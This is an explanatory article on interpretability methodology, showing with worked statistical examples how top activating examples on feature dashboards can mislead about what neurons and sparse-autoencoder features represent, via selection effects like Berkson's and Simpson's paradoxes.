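# How top activating examples can mislead about what a model's features represent

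## What does a feature dashboard show, and what can it not show?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and updates those numbers layer by layer to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. They usually study one unit inside the model at a time, collecting the passages on which its value is highest and looking for what they have in common. These passages are the unit's top activating examples, and the web page that displays them is a feature dashboard. This method is quick and often gives a sensible answer, but it can also make researchers confident in a wrong one, because the passages that activate a unit most strongly are a small and unusual part of all the passages that activate it.

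### Neurons, features and activations

The simplest unit is a neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the values of a layer's neurons on one token as

a = σ(W·γ(h) + b)

where h is the model's running list of numbers for that token, γ rescales it, W and b are weights that the model learned in training, and σ is a function that lets large positive values through and squashes negative ones towards zero. Each neuron has its own row of W. Its activation is therefore a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, passed through σ: one number per neuron per token.

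Many neurons can't be captured by a single description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each thing over several neurons.

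A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the spreading. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If x is the list of neuron values on a token, the activation of dictionary item i is

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, and w_i, b and c_i are learned weights. The SAE then rebuilds x as b + f_1(x)·d_1 + f_2(x)·d_2 + …, where each d_i is a fixed direction in the space of neuron values. Training penalises the rebuilding error and also the total of the activations, which pushes most of them to exactly zero on most tokens. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 entries.

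The word "feature" has no settled definition. Gurnee and colleagues use it for a property of the input that most people would recognise. On dashboards, it refers to a unit in the model, either a neuron or a direction that an SAE found. The dashboard sense is more useful for judging explanations because it separates the unit from any claim about what the unit represents.

### The parts of a dashboard

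Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a browsable page for every feature alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, and others adopted the layout. Neuronpedia, an open-source site that hosts such pages for many public models, calls its version an "Anthropic-style dashboard" in its guide *SAE Features*.

The top activating examples are short stretches of text, with a coloured background on the tokens where the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues drew theirs from 100 million tokens of training text and showed four tokens on either side of the selected one. They also included weaker activations by dividing the range between zero and the feature's maximum into equal intervals and taking examples from each. They did this because, in their experience, many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when a reader sees only the top examples. The corresponding part of Neuronpedia's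 guide mentions only "top activations".

A histogram shows the number of tokens at each activation strength. The density, which is the percentage of tokens with an activation above zero, usually appears next to it.

The last main part of a dashboard shows the feature's effect on the model's output. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Multiplying a feature's direction by the weights that lead from it to the output estimates how far the feature raises or lowers each token's logit. Dashboards list the tokens with the largest increases and decreases. Bricken and colleagues also set features to zero and displayed how the model's predictions changed. Neuronpedia lets visitors enter any text and see the feature's activations on it.

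The Neuronpedia page for feature 3299 in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows these parts together. The page begins with two machine-written explanations, one of them "references to visual representation or visualization concepts". The tokens the feature promotes most are " Visual" (3.38), "Visual" without the space (2.52) and "visual" (1.60). The values then drop to 1.13 for " Boost" and, a little further down, 1.02 for " Eclipse". The density is 0.037 percent, and the data are 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. That makes about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature was active on roughly 1,160 of them. Twenty top examples would cover under 2 percent of its activity.

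According to the same page, this SAE is applied before the model's first layer, where each token's vector depends only on which token it is and its position in the passage. The surrounding words therefore cannot affect the feature's activation. A visitor would not learn this from reading the example sentences about design and the arts.

### How an explanation comes about

A person interpreting a feature by hand reads the examples, looks for what the highlighted tokens share, writes a phrase describing it, and checks the phrase against the rest of the page. Bricken and colleagues used a scoring rubric for this process. Their annotator, who did not know whether a page belonged to a neuron or an SAE feature, first formed an interpretation from the promoted tokens and the examples at every activation level. The annotator then scored the interpretation out of 14, giving points for confidence in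 it, for how well the active and promoted tokens agreed with it, and for how specific it was. The work is slow, and the study covered only 162 features and neurons.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 instead of a person to read the top activating examples. Most automated methods since then are based on theirs.

1. Run a large body of text through the model under study and record the feature's activation on every token.
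2. Keep the passages with the highest activations.
3. Rescale the activations to whole numbers, for instance from 0 to 10, and write each passage as a list of tokens with their numbers.
4. Give the lists to a larger language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short statement of what the feature responds to.

Another model then tries to predict activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation is scored on those predictions. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, follows OpenAI's method for generating explanations. It takes one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, keeps the 20 with the highest average activation, and gives 5 of those to GPT-4, so the explanation is based on one in every 10,000 fragments.

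OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Its *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI interprets as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Readers who quote the explanations tend to need them to cover more than that behavior.

A common variant, MaxAct*, comes from a 2025 paper by Bruno Puri and colleagues. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as storing each feature's 1,000 highest activations and drawing 15 uniformly at random. The explainer sees the 15 passages with angle brackets around the active tokens, with more brackets for stronger activations. This gives more variety than taking the top 15, but all 15 still come from the feature's strongest activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran MaxAct* on 2.3 billion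 tokens. A feature as dense as the GPT-2 one above would fire about 850,000 times in that much text, so its 1,000 strongest activations would be the top 0.12 percent.

Other methods give the explainer a wider range of examples. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude 49 examples per feature: ten from the top interval, two from each of twelve lower intervals, five random passages, and ten in which the top activating tokens appear in other contexts. In 2025, Neuronpedia changed its method to list separately the tokens that come right after the strongest activations. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that the older method had labelled "citation numbers". The token after the strongest activation was always the digit 8, and the new method labelled the feature "say 8".

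### Why researchers rely on top examples

Nobody will read the full activity of every neuron on Neuronpedia, which hosts 8.6 million from 10 models, according to its *Introduction*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with one explainer model and $8,500 with another, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found the machine-written explanations similar to those that people write.

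Bricken and colleagues argue that an interpreter should get a feature's large activations right first, because they move the model's predictions more than small ones do. In their one-layer model, this larger effect follows almost directly from the arithmetic, but for deeper models they say the claim rests on conjecture and heuristic argument. Golimblevskaia and colleagues prefer to sample a feature's whole range, but they still think it makes sense to focus on the top activations for neurons, whose weaker activations are often noise.

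A feature's top activating examples are often coherent. Bricken and colleagues looked at a feature for DNA sequences, and all ten of their random examples above an activation of 6 were DNA, so a reader of those ten would have guessed the feature correctly. Few methods produce hypotheses to test on fresh text with so little effort. But coherence alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report that SAEs trained on models with random, untrained weights often get explanation scores close to those for trained models.

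### What the top list leaves open

Let f be the feature's activation on a token picked at random from the dataset. Let E be the event that this token, in its context, fits the explanation, and let t be a high threshold, just below the weakest example on the list. Someone who checks the top examples against the explanation is estimating

P(E | f > t)

which is the share of very strong activations that fit. The estimate is loose. If 18 percent of MaxAct*'s 1,000 stored passages did not fit, a draw of 15 would still contain no misfit about one time in twenty. It is also flattering, since whoever wrote the explanation wrote it to suit these very examples.

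Whether the explanation describes the feature depends on two other quantities. Specificity is P(E | f > 0), the share of all activating tokens that fit the explanation. Statisticians call this precision, and "specificity" means something else in medical testing. Sensitivity, or recall, is P(f > 0 | E), the share of fitting tokens on which the feature is active.

For specificity, let r be the fraction of the feature's active tokens that lie above t. Then

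P(E | f > 0) = r · P(E | f > t) + (1 − r) · P(E | 0 < f ≤ t)

The top list informs only the first term. On the GPT-2 page, twenty examples give an r of about 0.017, so a flawless list is compatible with any specificity from 1.7 percent to 100 percent. Samples from the lower intervals fill in the second term, and the histogram shows how many tokens fall in each interval. A reader can therefore make a rough estimate from a dashboard that has both, as long as they weight each interval by its number of tokens. Most activations are near zero, so weighting the intervals equally would count the rare strong activations far too heavily.

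Sensitivity is harder. Bayes' rule gives

P(f > 0 | E) = P(E | f > 0) · P(f > 0) / P(E)

The share of passages fitting the explanation on which the feature fires equals the feature's specificity times its density, divided by how common the concept is in the text. The list of activating examples doesn't show how common the concept is, because it includes only passages where the feature fired. However long the list gets, it leaves out passages that fit the explanation but didn't activate the feature.

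In an invented case, three features are each active on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and all of each feature's top 20 examples fit the explanation.

| Feature | Top 20 that fit | Active tokens that fit | All tokens that fit | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 950 | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| B | 20 | 100 | 105 | 10% | 95% |
| C | 20 | 950 | 19,000 | 95% | 5% |

The top lists are equally good for all three units, but the explanation is right only for A. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a unit like B is either polysemantic or responds to something more general than the label, while a unit like C responds to something narrower. For example, a unit labeled "French" might fire only on French nouns.

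For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature, 98 percent of tokens with activations above 5 are Arabic script, compared with 81 percent of all active tokens and 25 percent of those with the faintest activations. The top examples therefore make the explanation look somewhat more accurate than it is, though it still holds. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, so the feature's sensitivity (the share of Arabic script tokens it activates on) is 0.81 times its density (the share of all tokens it activates on) divided by 0.0013. Sensitivity would be 31 percent at a density of 0.05 percent and 93 percent at a density of 0.15 percent, yet the top examples could look the same. When the researchers examined Arabic text directly, they found five places where the feature was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature was active instead.

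Bricken and colleagues could run that check because Arabic letters occupy known blocks of the Unicode character table, so a short program can find Arabic text without using the feature. Most concepts have no such program, and they give text about fantasy games as an example.

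## How does looking only at the strongest activations create false patterns?

Sorting passages by activation and reading only the top of the list can make two unrelated properties look connected. The top passages do share what the reader sees in them, but they appear together because of the sorting. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox and knew it from medicine long before feature dashboards existed.

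### Berkson's hospital

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described the problem in 1946. His example, retold in Towards Data Science's *Berkson's Paradox in Machine Learning*, is a retrospective study that checks hospital patients' records for an association between a risk factor and a disease. In the usual version, the risk factor is diabetes and the disease is cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder.

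Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, 10 percent have diabetes, 2 percent have an inflamed gallbladder, and the two conditions are unrelated. Diabetes sends 5 percent of those who have it to hospital, an inflamed gallbladder sends 50 percent, and other causes send 2 percent of everyone, all independently. The hospital then holds about 783 diabetics, of whom 107 (14 percent) have an inflamed gallbladder, and about 2,682 people without diabetes, of whom 918 (34 percent) have one. A researcher with only the hospital's records would wrongly conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder inflammation.

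Diabetes doesn't protect against gallbladder disease. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, and a bad gallbladder is a common one. The encyclopedia article *Berkson's paradox* attributes the effect to the sample missing people with neither trait. In the invented city, 98 percent of people with neither condition are at home, where the researcher can't count them.

### Activation as a common effect

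In its general form, the paradox is that selecting cases by the value of a collider can produce a correlation between its causes even if they are independent. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper on the foundations of quantum physics, defines a collider as a variable with more than one direct cause. The paper's example is an imaginary Ivy College that admits students for academic or athletic excellence and doesn't require both. Among its students, the two talents are strongly anti-correlated because the college rejects everyone who has neither. *Towards Characterising Bayesian Network Models under Selection* (2018) gives "explaining away" as another name for this effect. Once you know that a student is a star athlete, you have less reason to think she is also brilliant at mathematics.

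A feature's activation is a collider almost by construction, because it depends on a weighted sum. If two properties of a text both add to that sum, selecting texts by their activation can create a false correlation between the properties, just as selecting students for admission does in the Ivy College example. This can happen even if the reader sees only the finished list of texts and never the activations. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) points out that conditioning on something downstream of a collider has the same kind of effect as conditioning on the collider itself, and a text's place on a dashboard is downstream of its activation.

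That paper is about training data, where a writer's or subject's gender can become associated with a date, a place or a discussion forum. *cc-Shapley* (2026) is a related paper on methods that score how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. It finds that collider bias can flip the sign of a variable's score, even in problems with two variables. Neither paper deals with top activating examples. Interpretability researchers don't seem to have described mistakes in reading dashboards as Berkson's paradox, or as Simpson's paradox, in which pooling several groups reverses a comparison that holds within each. A long list of interpretability projects from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a proposal to show that features belong to the model and not only to the dataset, but it mentions neither paradox.

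Using the two names for dashboards therefore means applying ordinary statistics to constructed features. The resulting percentages are exact for those features, but they do not measure how often real dashboards fail.

### Two properties that add up

Take a feature that responds to two properties of a text. Property A is that the text mentions a price, and property B is that it mentions an animal. Each occurs in 10 percent of texts, independently of the other. Count a property as 1 if the text has it and 0 if not, and let the activation be f = A + B. In 10,000 texts, the expected numbers are:

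| The text mentions | Texts | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| a price and an animal | 100 | 2 |
| a price only | 900 | 1 |
| an animal only | 900 | 1 |
| neither | 8,100 | 0 |

The feature fires on 1,900 texts, or 19 percent. A dashboard with 20 top examples would take all of them from the 100 texts in the first row. They would be adverts for puppies and reports from cattle markets, so a sensible reader would explain the feature as "the price of animals". That explanation has a sensitivity of 100 percent, because the feature fires on every text about the price of an animal. Its specificity is only 5.3 percent, because the other 1,800 firing texts, 94.7 percent, mention only a price or only an animal. The explanation "a price or an animal" would score 100 percent on both measures.

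The mistake is hard to spot because texts with both properties tend to have a topic of their own. Someone looking at 20 puppy adverts is likely to see a single topic rather than two separate properties that happen to occur together.

Rarer properties make it worse. If each occurs in a fraction p of texts, the share of firing texts with only one of them is

2p(1 − p) / (2p − p²) = 2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

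which is 94.7 percent for p = 10 percent and 99.5 percent for p = 1 percent. Many of the things that researchers hope to find in a model are rarer than one text in a hundred.

Texts with a single property account for most of the feature's activity even if texts where it fires harder count for more, as one might argue along the lines of Bricken and colleagues' case for starting with large activations. Weighting each text by its activation gives the 100 texts with both properties a total of 200 and the other 1,800 a total of 1,800, or 90 percent of the feature's activity.

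The top list would look the same for a feature that needs both properties. Suppose the model subtracts a constant from the sum before the ReLU. If the constant is 0.5, the feature fires at 0.5 on texts with one property and at 1.5 on texts with both. If the constant is 1, the feature is exactly zero on texts with one property and fires only on the 100 texts with both. This one learned number determines whether the feature means "or" or "and".

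The density is 19 percent for "or" and 1 percent for "and". A reader who knew how common prices and animals are in the dataset could rule out "and" from the density alone. Most readers don't know that, so they need to compare texts with each of the four combinations of prices and animals being present or absent.

Generating an input, instead of searching a dataset for one, doesn't avoid the problem. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes popular procedures for image models, which start with noise and change it step by step to maximise a neuron's activation. If a neuron adds two properties, its activation is highest when both are present, so the generated image would combine them, as the puppy adverts do.

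### Independent properties that look like rivals

In the price-and-animal example, the reader joined two properties that the feature treats separately. Studying every text on which the feature fires leads to the opposite error, the one Berkson described.

Of the 1,000 firing texts that mention an animal, 100 (10 percent) also mention a price. The other 900 firing texts don't mention an animal, so they must all mention a price, because otherwise the feature wouldn't have fired. In the dataset as a whole, 10 percent of texts mention a price, whether or not they mention an animal. The correlation between the two properties is therefore zero across all texts, but −0.9 across the firing ones. If each property appears in a fraction p of texts and the two are still uncorrelated across all texts, the correlation across the firing texts is −(1 − p), which approaches −1 as the properties get rarer.

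A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate the feature might decide that it has two meanings that hardly ever occur together, or even that people who write about animals avoid talking about money. Bricken and colleagues' dashboards also show examples from lower intervals of activation, which would keep a reader from labeling the feature "the price of animals". But the reader could still conclude that the two properties exclude each other, because every text with an activation of exactly 1 has one property and lacks the other.

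The pattern accurately describes the firing texts, but it can't predict what happens when a text is changed. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) notes that correlations from conditioning on a collider normally don't support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. A student at Ivy College would not have been better academically just because they were worse at sports. Similarly, deleting the price from a text won't add an animal to it, and if the text already has an animal, the feature will still fire at 1.

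*cc-Shapley* argues that removing collider bias requires intervention, so methods that only observe can't do it. Interpretability researchers can intervene more easily than Berkson's doctors could. A doctor can't give people diabetes to see what happens to their gallbladders, but anyone with access to the model can write a sentence that contains a price and no animal, then measure the activation.

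### Properties that vary in strength

Most properties, such as how formal or angry a text is, vary by degree. MacIver (2020), in *Berkson's paradox is everywhere*, illustrates the continuous case with professional tennis players, who he says tend to be either tall or fast, though he admits he doesn't know whether this is true. Players need enough height and speed combined to become professionals, so those with less of one need more of the other.

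Suppose A and B are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation rises with A + B, and a researcher keeps only the 1 percent of texts with the highest activations. Among those texts, the correlation between A and B is about −0.82.

The sum S = A + B and the difference D = A − B each have variance 2. Their covariance is Var(A) − Var(B) = 0, and because A and B are independent normal variables, this makes S and D independent. Selecting texts by S therefore doesn't change the distribution of D, so its variance is still 2.

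The variance of S shrinks a great deal. Dividing S by √2 gives a standard normal variable, and the top 1 percent of that lies above z = 2.326. The variance of what is left of a standard normal after removing everything below z is

v = 1 + zλ − λ², with λ = φ(z) / P(Z > z)

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and P(Z > z) is the share above it. Here φ(z) is 0.02665 and the share is 0.01, so λ = 2.665 and v = 0.097. The variance of S among the selected texts is 2v, or 0.194.

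Now turn back to A = (S + D)/2 and B = (S − D)/2. Among the selected texts,

Var(A) = Var(B) = (2v + 2)/4 = (1 + v)/2

Cov(A, B) = (2v − 2)/4 = −(1 − v)/2

and the correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

−(1 − v)/(1 + v) = −0.903/1.097 ≈ −0.82

In plainer terms, the texts at the top all have nearly the same total, so a text with more of A has to have less of B. A stricter cut makes the totals more alike:

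| Share of texts kept | v | Average of A (and of B) | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.363 | 0.56 | −0.47 |
| 10% | 0.169 | 1.24 | −0.71 |
| 1% | 0.097 | 1.88 | −0.82 |
| 0.1% | 0.068 | 2.38 | −0.87 |

Both kinds of error now appear in the same list. In the top 1 percent, A and B each average nearly two standard deviations above normal, and more than 98 percent of the texts are above average in both, compared with 25 percent of all texts. A reader may therefore conclude that the feature represents A and B together. Within the list, A and B also trade off against each other. A reader who scored 20 of these texts for A and B and ran a standard significance test would nearly always find a significant trade-off, even though there is none in the language as a whole.

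A list of top examples can also hide a real correlation. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* credits a case of this to Pigou in 1911. In the normal model, if A and B have a positive correlation ρ in the full dataset, the variances of S and D become 2(1 + ρ) and 2(1 − ρ). The correlation in the top 1 percent is zero when v(1 + ρ) = 1 − ρ, which gives ρ = (1 − v)/(1 + v) ≈ 0.82. Two strongly correlated properties would therefore look unrelated to someone who read only the top examples.

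A ReLU doesn't change this, because it keeps positive values in the same order. The normal distribution matters much more. It makes very large values so rare that a huge total most likely comes from both properties being fairly high. If very large values are more common, one property alone can place a text among the top activations.

### A rare cause that fills the list

Suppose that a feature fires for two separate reasons and that 99 percent of its firings come from the common one. The common cause produces activations with an average of 1 and the rare cause produces activations with an average of 3. Both follow an exponential distribution, in which each further step up in activation cuts the number of remaining cases by the same proportion. Among activations above a threshold t, the odds that one came from the rare cause are

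(0.01 · e^(−t/3)) / (0.99 · e^(−t)) = e^(2t/3) / 99

These odds start at 1 to 99, roughly double with each extra unit of activation, and are even at t = 6.9. For a feature that fires 100,000 times in the dataset, the cut-off for the top 20 is about 11.8, and on average 19 of the 20 examples come from the rare cause. An explanation based on these examples would cover 1 percent of the feature's firings and 3 percent of its total activation. This is tail dominance, in which the cause whose activations extend furthest into the high values supplies the top examples, even if it rarely operates.

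This problem comes from the same selection as Berkson's paradox, but it doesn't involve a false correlation. Unlike most sampling problems, it gets worse with more data. In the example, the top 20 would contain about 3 examples of the rare cause after 1,000 firings, 10 after 10,000, and 19 after 100,000. A researcher who ran more text through the model to be careful would see the explanation change from the common cause to the rare one, even though the feature stayed the same.

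Picking at random from a longer list of strong activations, as MaxAct* does, helps a little. If this feature fired 850,000 times, about 640 of its 1,000 strongest activations would still come from the rare cause.

Gurnee and colleagues report a real case that fits this explanation, though they don't analyse it in these terms. They found neurons that activate for the names of particular types of athletes, but when they ranked tokens by the neurons' average activation, they saw that these were more general sport neurons. An average includes every occurrence of a token, so a few extreme ones count for less. However, the same researchers point out that statistics about the whole distribution can hide rare features. In the invented example, the rare cause makes up 3 percent of the total activation, so someone looking at averages could easily miss it.

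Researchers disagree about how often neurons and features really add up separate causes. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that many neurons that appear to have several meanings have only one. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, gives the example of a neuron that seems to respond to cars and dogs but really responds to V-shaped pictures. He considers this a valuable contribution but doubts that such neurons will be enough to understand language models, partly because the models seem to carry out more independent computations than they have neurons. He also worries that maximum-activating examples "tell a plausible but incomplete story", and he is waiting for the technical report before making up his mind.

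If the essay is right about a given neuron, the model of two added properties is wrong for it. The neuron would be responding to V shapes, which occur in both cars and dogs, so "cars or dogs" would be as wrong as "cars and dogs together". Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case in a neuron that activates on all passive verbs. On closer study, it also activated on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that modify a noun, a grouping for which English grammar has no single word. They warn against assuming that a model divides up the world in ways people find convenient. Someone who finds that a feature fires on prices and on animals should therefore check what the two kinds of text have in common before labelling it "prices or animals".

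## How can mixing different kinds of text reverse what a feature seems to prefer?

Averaging a feature's activation over every use of a word avoids selecting only the strongest activations, but the average also depends on the kinds of text the word appears in. If a word appears mostly in text where the feature is already strongly active, it can have a higher average than another word even though the feature responds to it slightly less in each kind of text, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

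### Kidney stones

The standard example comes from London hospitals between 1972 and 1985. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, counted a treatment as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of patients and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, in 83 percent. The blog post *Confounding* splits the same patients by the size of their stones:

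| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery succeeded more often than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones, but less often overall. Doctors tried to reserve it for patients with very large stones, which are harder to treat, so 75 percent of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23 percent of the keyhole patients. If doctors had used each treatment on the full mix of 357 small and 343 large stones, with the success rates in the table, open surgery would have succeeded 83 percent of the time and keyhole surgery 78 percent.

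Stone size is a confounder here, meaning a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, separates the reversal, which is ordinary arithmetic, from the paradox, which is people's surprise at it. He thinks people are surprised because they read the percentages as effects of the treatments. Pearl proves that no treatment can be worse for patients with small stones, worse for patients with large stones and better for patients overall, as long as choosing the treatment doesn't change how many patients have each kind of stone. People's intuition about effects is therefore correct, and their mistake is to assume that the pooled percentages measure those effects.

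### Two words in code and prose

Suppose a dataset of computer code and prose contains the words X and Y 100 times each, and a feature's activation on each use depends only on the word and the kind of text.

| Text | Uses of X | Activation on X | Uses of Y | Activation on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10 | 9 | 90 | 8 |
| Prose | 90 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 3.6 (mean) | 100 | 7.4 (mean) |

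X has the higher activation in code and in prose, yet its pooled mean is less than half of Y's. The pooled mean of a word w is a weighted sum over the two contexts:

mean(w) = P(code | w) · mean(w in code) + P(prose | w) · mean(w in prose)

For the two words this gives

mean(X) = 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 3 = 0.9 + 2.7 = 3.6

mean(Y) = 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 2 = 7.2 + 0.2 = 7.4

The code term causes the reversal. X's activation of 9 has a weight of only 0.1, while Y's activation of 8 has a weight of 0.9, so Y leads by 6.3 on that term. X leads by only 2.5 on the prose term, so Y's total is higher.

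The example also shows how little imbalance a reversal needs. Using X instead of Y adds 1 to the activation in either kind of text, and code adds 6 for either word, so

mean(X) − mean(Y) = 1 − 6 · [P(code | Y) − P(code | X)]

Y's pooled mean is higher than X's whenever Y's share of code exceeds X's by more than one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. If 40 percent of X's uses and 60 percent of Y's were in code, Y's pooled mean would still be higher, at 5.6 compared with 5.4 for X.

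"Code" is the best short explanation of this feature, because the kind of text changes the activation six times as much as the choice between the words "X" and "Y" does. The label "Y" would be wrong, and "X" wouldn't be much better.

Pooling can also exaggerate a real preference. Suppose the feature's activations on X and Y were swapped, so that Y led by 1 in both kinds of text. The pooled means would then be 8.4 for Y and 2.6 for X, a gap of 5.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses the term "amalgamation paradox" for cases where the pooled association is stronger or weaker than the association in any of the groups. It also cites simulations in which the probability of a full reversal was 3 percent or less, but warns that such figures depend on how the groups arise. Many words appear almost entirely in one kind of writing, so the simulations are a poor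 guide to how often a feature's averages reverse.

### Which displays mislead

Averaging each word's activations across different kinds of text can reverse which words a feature seems to prefer. Gurnee and colleagues used a ranking based on such averages when they reinterpreted their athlete neurons as more general sport neurons. Their conclusion may well be right, but a word can rank high because of the text around it.

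A list of strong activations misleads for a different reason. The invented feature exceeds 7 on exactly 100 uses, all of them in code. Y accounts for 90 of these because 90 percent of the uses in code are Y, but a reader would probably conclude that the feature prefers Y. Splitting the list by context wouldn't change it, because this is a base-rate effect and not Simpson's paradox.

A strict top ten would consist of the ten uses of X in code, all at 9, and would correctly show that X activates the feature more strongly than Y. This result depends on the activations having no noise. If the activations in each cell varied around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, about seven of the top ten would be Y, because Y appears in code nine times as often as X. Any single use of X in code would still be more than four times as likely to make the list as a single use of Y in code.

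To correct for this, a reader has to divide the number of strong activations by the number of uses in the same kind of text. In the noise-free example, that gives 10 out of 10 for X in code and 90 out of 90 for Y in code, so the feature's activation is equally likely to exceed 7 on either word. Dividing by all uses of each word instead gives 10 percent for X and 90 percent for Y, a large difference that exists in neither kind of text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this effect of pooling as Yule's association paradox. The standard parts of a dashboard don't include the counts a reader would need to notice it.

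### When splitting is right

The split figures aren't always the ones to trust, as Edward Simpson already knew in 1951. Pearl describes how Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick sharpened the point in 1981: for the same table of numbers, the pooled answer can be right in one situation and the split answer in another. Which one is right depends on how the data came about, and you can't tell that from the numbers alone.

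Pearl's rule, the back-door criterion, starts from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To measure the effect of a cause on an outcome, a researcher may split by a grouping variable if it meets two conditions:

- the cause does not influence the grouping variable;
- the grouping variable blocks every path between cause and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the cause.

In the example, the question is how the word affects the activation. Someone writing a program is more likely to use Y than someone writing a letter, and the surrounding code raises the activation whichever word they use. The kind of text therefore influences both the word and the activation, and the word doesn't determine the kind of text, so it is right to compare X and Y separately within each kind. That comparison shows that the feature responds slightly more to X.

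The same numbers could come from a different experiment, in which a researcher inserts X or Y at random into 200 neutral sentences. The table's rows now record whether another feature, in an earlier layer of the model, is active on the word, rather than whether the text is code or prose. This earlier feature raises the activation of the one under study, and it is active in 90 percent of the sentences with Y but only 10 percent of those with X, because of the words themselves. Y therefore does cause higher activation, and the correct comparison is 7.4 for Y against 3.6 for X. Splitting the results by the earlier feature would put X ahead by 1, because Y produces its higher activation through that feature.

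A variable in this position is called a mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example in which birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots. A study that compared only women with the same pregnancy status would miss this protective effect. Researchers sometimes want this, for instance to measure the chemical's effect alone. Similarly, the split figures for X and Y would show the effect the words have other than through the earlier feature, provided nothing else influences both features.

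Checking that the grouping came before the word isn't enough either. Pearl describes a variable that adds bias when researchers split by it, even though the cause doesn't influence it. The variable is a collider, meaning that two hidden causes both affect it. He also shows that a comparison can reverse repeatedly as a researcher adds variables. In his example, students who smoke get better grades overall, worse grades within every age group, and better grades again within every combination of age and parental income.

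The blog post *Simpson's paradox* demonstrates how much freedom this leaves. It shows that in a regression, which estimates the effect of one variable while holding others fixed, a suitable choice of control variable can flip the sign of any result. The invented feature follows the equation

activation = 2 + [X] + 6 · [code]

where [X] is 1 for the word X and 0 for Y, and [code] is 1 in code and 0 in prose. Replace [code] with a score S = [code] + [X]/3, and the same activations follow

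activation = 2 − [X] + 6 · S

With S held fixed, X now appears to lower the activation by 1. A researcher could use a score like S by accident. For example, they might ask a language model to rate how code-like each passage is, and the rating might go up whenever the passage contains X. The score fails Pearl's first condition because X influences it.

*Simpson's paradox* reports that in interpretability work it is often extremely unclear which variables to control. Everything inside a trained network follows from its input, so nearly everything correlates with everything else. It is often easier to run an experiment that avoids the choice. A researcher can put X in all 200 passages, then put Y in its place, and compare the average activations. If the activations follow the table, the averages are 6 for X and 5 for Y, even if nobody thought to divide the passages into code and prose. Both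 words now have the same mix of contexts, so the pooled comparison can't reverse. The drawback is that some of the edited passages will be ones that nobody would write, and the feature's response to them may be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary text.

### An average that hides opposite effects

Mixing cases in equal amounts doesn't make their average informative about each one, as researchers found in steering experiments. Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation, or adding some other chosen direction to the model's internal activity, and the researchers measure how the output changes.

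*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, gives an example from a set of test questions about gun rights. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the average over all questions moved smoothly in the intended direction, but the results for a significant fraction of individual questions moved the opposite way.

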